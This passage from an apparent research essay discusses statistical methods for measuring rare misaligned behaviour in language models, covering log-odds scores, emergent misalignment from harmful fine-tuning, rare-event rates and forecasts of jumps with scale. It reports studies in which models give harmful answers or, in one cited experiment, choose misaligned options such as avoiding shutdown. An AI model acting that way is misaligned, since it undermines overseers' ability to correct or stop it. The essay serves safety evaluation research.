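and the preference for misalignment is $S=q(y^m\mid x)-q(y^a\mid x)$, where $y^m$ is a misaligned answer and $y^a$ an aligned one. They warn that this measure "does not directly estimate generated misalignment", and they count misaligned free responses separately.

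They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. To find which parts of the network contributed to misalignment, they replaced the output of a few attention heads with that of the original model. The results below come from nine prompts, with 16 free responses to each.

| Training data | Preference score | Score with three heads replaced | Misaligned responses | Misaligned with five heads replaced |
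|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | −0.066 | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial | 0.013 | −0.107 | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports | −0.022 | −0.122 | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The scores are averages per token, so a score near zero can still mean a strong preference for one whole answer. If every answer had 200 tokens, the total log-odds would be −1.8, 2.6 and −4.4. Choosing between just the two fixed answers, the models would then pick the misaligned one 14%, 93% and 1% of the time. These percentages are far from the observed rates, although the rates seem to agree with the per-token scores if a score near zero is taken to mean that a model misbehaves about half the time.

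The reason is that a misalignment rate adds up the probabilities of every possible misaligned answer:

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid x)=\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{misaligned answers}}p(y\mid x).$$

The preference score uses one term from this sum and one from the corresponding sum for aligned answers. The two terms can be equal while the sums are very different.

Changes in the score were more informative about the misalignment rate than its level was. Replacing heads lowered the score by 0.057 in the medical model, 0.100 in the third model and 0.120 in the financial model, and the misalignment rate fell by 16, 31 and 38 percentage points respectively. This modestly supports using relative likelihoods to compare versions of one model. The support is limited because there were only three models and the number of heads replaced differed between the two measures.

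### Answers the model would never write

A fixed answer may be so unlike a model's own writing that its probability is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in tests of misgendering, where a model refers to someone with the wrong pronoun. The prompts stated or showed which pronoun a person uses. One test checked which pronoun made a prepared sentence most probable, and the other checked which pronoun the model used when it wrote its own continuation.

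Across six models and three datasets, the two tests disagreed in 20.2% of cases. On one dataset of prepared sentences, the correlation between them was close to zero, ranging from −0.05 to 0.18. It was higher, between 0.40 and 0.76, on another dataset, where the researchers made the test sentences from text the models had generated.

The usual remedy is to use the model's own text, but part of the improvement in agreement is built in, because a model that has just written "she" in a sentence will probably also assign a high probability to "she" there. Some disagreement also comes from chance, since the same model could use different pronouns in repeated continuations. Subramonian and colleagues read 2,400 continuations and found that models often repeated the person's name or occupation instead of using a pronoun. A prepared sentence with a gap for a pronoun cannot record this outcome.

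They recommend matching the test to the way people will use the model, which for a chat model means letting it write. In a study of scale, the source of the fixed answers also matters. Haseeb and Tahir took all of theirs from the medical model, which they acknowledge may favour its style. If a researcher took every answer from the largest model in a family, the smaller models would be scored on unfamiliar text, and preferences might appear to change with size. Researchers could measure the effect of the source by having every model contribute answers and scoring each answer with every model.

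### Many wordings for one action

A model can express one action in many ways, and a likelihood test usually scores only one of them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" split probability between them even when they mean the same thing, so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one that has fewer synonyms.

The same effect can reverse the sign of proxy log-odds. Suppose a model takes the proxy action 60% of the time, split equally among three wordings, and always uses the same wording for the intended action. A test that lists one wording of each compares 20% with 40% and gives log-odds of −0.7, but the true value is 0.4. If a larger model used only the listed wording for the proxy action, the measured log-odds would rise from −0.7 to 0.4 even though its preference had not changed.

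Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show how to limit the possible error. Suppose the listed wordings have probabilities $p_P$ and $p_I$, leaving $u=1-p_P-p_I$ for everything else. Other wordings can reverse the choice only if $u$ is at least as large as the gap between $p_P$ and $p_I$. The same reasoning gives limits for the true log-odds:

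$$\ln\frac{p_P}{p_I+u}\;\le\;\ell\;\le\;\ln\frac{p_P+u}{p_I}.$$

If the two probabilities are 55% and 35%, the log-odds must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. If they are 2% and 1%, the log-odds could be anywhere from −3.9 to 4.6. For an answer of several paragraphs, the remaining probability $u$ is almost 1, and the limits are too wide to be useful.

Holtzman and colleagues divide each answer's probability by how likely that answer is without the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this helped when the prompt did not list the options, but that it generally reduced accuracy for models that did better with the options listed. They instead list the options and give one or two examples. With two examples, other wordings could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models. But listing the options lowered the accuracy of some models trained only to predict text. In a test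 of goals, listing the options could also suggest a proxy action that the model would not otherwise have produced. Researchers can avoid listing options by letting the model answer freely, grouping the responses by meaning and counting them.

### Answer length

Each extra token usually lowers an answer's total log-probability, so short answers tend to get higher summed scores. Averaging per token removes this tendency but can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the proxy answer has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the intended answer has 30 tokens with an average of −0.3. The proxy answer then has the higher total, −5 against −9, but the intended answer has the higher average by 0.2 nats per token.

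A difference in length between the answers can also create a false trend with scale. If a larger model assigned every token a log-probability 0.1 higher, the totals would become −4 and −6, and the preference for the proxy would fall from 4 nats to 2. The difference between the per-token averages would stay the same. However, that difference is not the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other, because the probability that a model writes an answer depends on the total.

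The best remedy is to compare answers of similar length, but this restricts which answers a researcher can use. Nadaf first allowed pairs to differ by at most 16 tokens, and then by 32. These limits excluded the most strongly misaligned answers, which tended to be long, so Nadaf raised the limit to 96. If fine-tuning raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a pair differing by 96 tokens would shift by 9.6 nats, about twice the average difference between insecure and educational code. Reporting both totals and per-token averages would show whether a conclusion depends on length.

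### First tokens and written answers

Researchers often avoid long answers by asking a multiple-choice question and comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply. This works only if the model starts its reply with one of those letters. A chat model may begin with "I" and go on to refuse, and the comparison then picks an answer that the model never gives.

*Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two methods on MMLU. The models are old and small by today's standards, but the results show that the choice of method can strongly affect a comparison.

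| Model | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Mistral is 23 points more accurate than Gemma when scored by first token, but only 3 points more accurate when scored by written answer. The accuracy of the two Llama models improves with size by a similar amount on both measures, so first-token scoring does not always distort a trend within a model family.

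*My Answer is C* (2024) also reports that first tokens are a very poor guide to written answers, especially on sensitive questions that a model is likely to refuse. This is a particular concern for tests of misaligned behaviour. *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) finds a similar mismatch and attributes the popularity of probability-based scoring to limited computing resources. Researchers usually address the problem by reading the written answer. Those who want to keep a continuous measure should at least report how much probability falls on the listed answer letters.

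### Actions chosen after reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it acts, and two samples from the same prompt can reason towards different actions. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) points out that the probability of an answer after one piece of reasoning need not equal the model's overall probability of taking the action. If $z$ is a piece of reasoning, the overall probability is

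$$P(a)=\sum_z p(z)\,p(a\mid z).$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the proxy action in 10% of runs and to the intended action in the other 90%. After the reasoning, its log-odds of taking the proxy action are 6 in the first case and −6 in the second. The model takes the proxy action in about 10% of runs, but the log-odds from any single run would imply that it does so almost always or almost never. Averaging the log-odds across runs gives −4.8, which corresponds to a rate of only 0.8%.

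The remedy is to sample many pieces of reasoning and average the action probabilities that follow them. This gives the right answer but removes most of the advantage over counting actions. In the example, the action is almost certain once the reasoning is complete, so averaging needs only about 3% fewer samples than counting for the same precision.

Giving every model the same reasoning makes the final choice easier to compare, but it leaves out any effect of scale or training on the reasoning itself. Researchers also cannot rely on reading the reasoning alone, because models trained to choose A sometimes contradicted their own correct solutions. Researchers have done little to measure how far conditional and overall probabilities differ in practice.

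### Models that withhold probabilities

Outside researchers often cannot calculate log-odds. Access to token probabilities depends on how the developer serves the model, as *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes the same limit on its likelihood-based method, which developers can use on any of their models but outsiders can use only where these probabilities are available. Some services return only the most probable tokens (Haseeb and Tahir, for example, requested the top 20 from their judge), and a rare proxy action could easily be missing from such a list.

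Asking a model what it would do is easier than observing it, but much less reliable. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models, including closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 86 everyday tasks and ran each task three times. They classified each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as whether the agent asked the user for missing information. The models' descriptions of their own behaviour matched what they most often did on only about half of these aspects.

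Outsiders can still run a closed model repeatedly and count what it does. Developers can measure likelihoods and outcomes together. Before using log-odds to track behaviour too rare to count, they should check that changes in the log-odds match those in the counted rate where the behaviour is common. Even if they match, relative likelihoods may be hard to forecast for larger models.

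## Estimating small rates and testing for a jump

In most cases of apparent emergence, small models show no proxy pursuit and a larger model does. A measured rate of zero is meaningful only if the small models were tested in enough trials.

### What no hits in 100 trials can mean

If each trial ends in proxy pursuit with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no proxy choices in $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate still compatible with zero hits, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

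$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No proxy choices in 100 trials still allows a true rate of about 3%.

The smallest of the six invented models, with log-odds of −5, has a true rate of 0.67%. Since $0.9933^{100}\approx0.51$, about half of 100-trial tests would produce no hits. The next model, with a rate of 4.7%, would typically produce five. The log-odds rise by 2 units between these models, as at every other step, but a graph showing 0% and then 5% would look as if a new behavior had appeared. With 100 trials each, the difference between zero hits and five is not statistically significant ($p=0.06$ by Fisher's exact test).

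Zero hits in 100 trials put the log-odds below about −3.5 but set no lower limit. A model at −6 and one at −16 would usually both score zero.

The textbook interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, fails here because it has zero width when $\hat p=0$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For zero hits in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7% and the Bayesian interval from 0.03% to 3.6%. Both upper limits exceed 3% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. The Bayesian interval excludes zero by construction, so its lower limit is not evidence that the model ever pursues the proxy.

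At a hit rate of $p$, it takes about $3/p$ trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit. That is 450 trials at a rate of 0.67% and 3 million at one in a million. Measuring the rate takes more trials. The standard error of $\ln(n_P/n_I)$ is roughly $\sqrt{1/n_P+1/n_I}$, so when hits are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits. A standard error of 0.2 requires 25 hits, which takes about 3,700 trials at a rate of 0.67%.

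### Why repeated trials count for less

Ten answers to one prompt share whatever makes that prompt tempting, so they are not ten independent trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling them as if they were. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes a correction from survey statistics called the design effect:

$$D=1+\rho\,(n-1),$$

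where $n$ is the number of trials per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials on the same prompt. Suppose a test has ten prompts with ten trials each, and $\rho=0.3$. Then $D=3.7$, intervals widen by a factor of $\sqrt{3.7}\approx1.9$, and the 100 trials are worth about 27 independent ones. Zero hits would now allow a true rate of about 11%. If the prompt settled the outcome completely, the test would have only ten independent trials, and the limit would be 26%.

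The correction can be large. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages multiplied the standard error by 3.05, so the benchmark is only as precise as about 1,000 independent questions.

Extra samples per prompt help only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, unlimited resampling removes two-thirds of the variance. The rest comes from which questions the researcher happened to choose. Greedy decoding, which turns off the model's randomness, makes the estimate less precise. In the same example, it rounds each question's score to 0 or 1, so the variance between questions is three times what it would be with exact probabilities.

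Giving every model the same items helps. If two models' item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them item by item halves the variance of the difference.

Training runs are also clusters, because all the trials from one run share the same initial weights and data order. Testing one model on a million prompts therefore can't show how much the result would differ in another run of the same size. If the log-odds vary across such runs with a standard deviation of 1, a single run estimates the average for its size with a standard error of 1, however thoroughly it is tested. Four runs reduce the standard error to 0.5.

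*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles repeated answers by resampling whole clusters instead of single observations. With one run per size, each size has only one cluster, so there is nothing to resample. Even several runs per size may be too few for standard methods. Four runs at each of five sizes give 20 clusters, but according to *GYROval*, these methods need about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time.

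### Sampling until the behaviour appears

A researcher can run trials until a set number of passes occurs, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version of this PassUntil. For each test item, they sample answers one at a time and check each before generating the next. They stop after $r$ passes, where $r$ is 1 or 2, or at a cap of 10,000 or 100,000 samples. If reaching $r$ passes takes $K$ samples, the estimated pass rate is $r/K$.

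They then assumed that the pass rate $P$ follows the same kind of curve as exact-match accuracy in Schaeffer and colleagues' model, so that $\ln(-\ln P)$ falls linearly with the logarithm of model size. For two series of models trained on different data, they fitted this line to six models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the pass rate of a seventh with 2.4 billion. Some predictions used one curve for the whole test, while others used a curve for each item, relying on the loss on the correct answer for items that small models hardly ever passed.

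| Task | Actual pass rate | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (code-only series) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming problems (mixed-text series) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date reasoning | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value, and the worst item-by-item prediction was off by 19%. These are good results for rates this low. A single sample on each of the 41 film questions would have produced no passes about 90% of the time. But the extrapolation was short, because the held-out model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

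Results were less regular on eight other tasks. On five of them, improvement sped up as models grew, so a straight line fitted to the small models' results would have underestimated the larger models' performance. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, with a faster-improving one taking over, but they describe their check of this idea as superficial. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 tries.

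High resolution is not the same as precision. If the first proxy choice comes on the 150th trial, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 2.4%. The estimate is also too high on average. With $r=1$, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac1K\right]=\frac{p\,(-\ln p)}{1-p},$$

which for a true rate of 0.67% is 3.4%, five times too high. With $r=2$ it is about twice too high. The exaggeration for $r=1$ grows as the behaviour gets rarer, so it flattens the trend just where small models lie. Using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ with $r$ of at least 2 removes the bias.

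PassUntil also relies on assumptions that proxy pursuit would often break. Hu and colleagues restrict it to tasks on which random guessing scores zero. On a distinguishing test with two options, a model with no preference takes the proxy action half the time, so sampling until it does mostly measures guessing. The fitted curve, like Krajewski and colleagues' curve, also has to approach 100% with enough scale, and the rate of proxy pursuit may not. The method also needs a checker with very few false positives. Unit tests for code seldom pass a wrong program, but if a judge model wrongly flags one response in a thousand, sampling until the first flag will never give a rate much below 0.1%. The method suits specific actions that are hard to take by accident and easy to verify, such as deleting a named file.

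When token probabilities are available, importance sampling requires fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that can be observed only through their outputs, and applies it to severe overuse of computing resources.

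Angell and colleagues also show that greedy decoding can miss many harmful answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of 313 requests they should have refused. Over 10,000 samples per request, the Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and the Qwen model to 64%. Harmless rewording could change the rate of harmful answers to a request by orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one prompt does not reliably predict the rate for others.

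### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation between prompts to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They first measure each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question, from token probabilities or by repeated sampling. They convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest. Through these they fit a straight line,

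$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extending the line to $S=1/n$ gives the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts.

Suppose the tenth-highest probability in a test of 1,000 prompts is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. Then $-\ln p$ is 6.9 for the first and 4.6 for the second, so it falls by a third for a prompt that is ten times rarer. If the line continues, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts cuts $-\ln p$ for the riskiest prompt by another third. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of 13%.

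One of their experiments comes close to testing proxy pursuit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown, under up to 100,000 different system prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 when no prompt in the small set had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other option. Forecasts of how often a system prompt would make the misaligned answer more likely were off by a factor of about 11 on average. That is crude, but forecasts from fitting a bell curve to all the scores were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

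The method extrapolates over the number of prompts, not over model size. A developer could run it on each model in a family and compare the forecasts, but the method does not predict how the next model will behave.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the test and on the test containing the kinds of prompt that will score highest in use. They applied the forecast to eleven language models, using real user prompts marked as toxic and measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

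The second assumption is the greater problem for goal misgeneralization. In use, a model may encounter situations that separate the two goals in a way nobody anticipated. A test drawn from situations like those in training would contain none of these, so its ten highest scores would not reflect them. The forecast therefore needs a varied set of tests that distinguish the two goals.

### Comparing a smooth trend with a jump

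Accurate rates at each size still leave open whether the preference drifted or jumped. To find out, a researcher can train several seeds at each size, give them all the same items, and record proxy, intended and "neither" outcomes separately. Let $x_i$ be the number of fourfold increases above the smallest size. For item $j$ and run $k$ at size $i$, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{q_{ijk}}{1-q_{ijk}}=f(x_i)+u_j+w_jx_i+v_{ik},$$

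where $q$ is the chance of the proxy choice when the model makes either choice. The terms $u_j$ and $w_j$ let items differ in how tempting they are and in how they respond to scale, and $v_{ik}$ lets runs of the same size differ.

The regression should be fit to the counts themselves. Runs with no hits have undefined log-odds, and dropping them distorts the trend. At a true rate of 0.67% and 100 trials per run, about half the runs would be dropped, and the rest would average 1.4%, about twice the true rate.

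The researcher then compares three shapes for $f$: a straight line, $\alpha+\beta x$; a line with a bend, where the slope changes at some size; and a line with a change-point, where a constant $\delta$ is added above some size $c$. The researcher fits each shape without the largest model, then uses the fit to predict that model's result.

In the following invented results, each model size has four runs of 5,000 tests each. The log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across runs of the same size, so the average for each size has a standard error of about 0.5.

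| Relative size | Neither outcome | Average proxy log-odds | Equivalent proxy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −5.1 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 42% | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 16 | 25% | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 12% | −2.3 | 9% |
| 256 | 5% | −1.5 | 18% |
| 1,024 | held out | held out | held out |

The rates seem to rise sharply between the third and fourth sizes. Competence can't explain this, because the last two columns leave out the "neither" cases. The log-odds also rise faster there, by 1.8 compared with 0.4 to 0.8 elsewhere. The best-fitting change-point falls in that gap, with a jump of 1.3 that multiplies the odds by 3.6. But a straight line also fits acceptably. The jump has a standard error of 0.9, so its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, even before allowing for the researcher's choice of the most favourable of four gaps.

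| Shape of trend | Forecast log-odds at size 1,024 | Forecast rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.7 | 34% |
| Bend at size 16 | 0.0 | 49% |
| Jump between 16 and 64 | −1.1 | 26% |

The held-out model is unlikely to show which forecast is right. Given the errors in the line and in the new measurement, the straight-line forecast has a 95% range of 11% to 68%, which includes the other two forecasts. Holding out a model is a fair way to test whether a developer can forecast, but it gives only weak evidence about whether a jump occurred at smaller sizes, because the trend beyond a jump can look much like the trend without one.

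### What four or five sizes can decide

The next table shows how large a jump near the middle of the range must be for a study to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a straight-line trend. The calculation again assumes a standard error of 0.5 at each model size, and it corrects for looking for a jump in every gap between sizes.

| Number of sizes | Standard error of the jump | Smallest jump reliably detected | Effect on the odds |
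|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.6 | multiplied by 37 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3.0 | multiplied by 21 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.3 | multiplied by 10 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.7 | multiplied by 6 |

We can therefore detect only very large jumps in a family of four or five models. Most published families have one run per size, so their standard error is twice the one assumed here.

With 25 runs per size, the standard error would fall to 0.2, and the same five averages would rule out a straight line. Both a jump and a bend would still fit, and only models between sizes 16 and 64 could distinguish them. If the preference jumped, the whole extra rise of 1.3 would fall between two neighboring sizes, however closely the sizes were spaced, whereas a bend would spread the rise over all the new sizes.

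The regression also assumes that runs of the same size scatter around a single average. If they split into two groups, as some of the small transformers trained by Zhao and colleagues did, the researcher should model the share of runs in each group instead. That would take many more than four runs per size.
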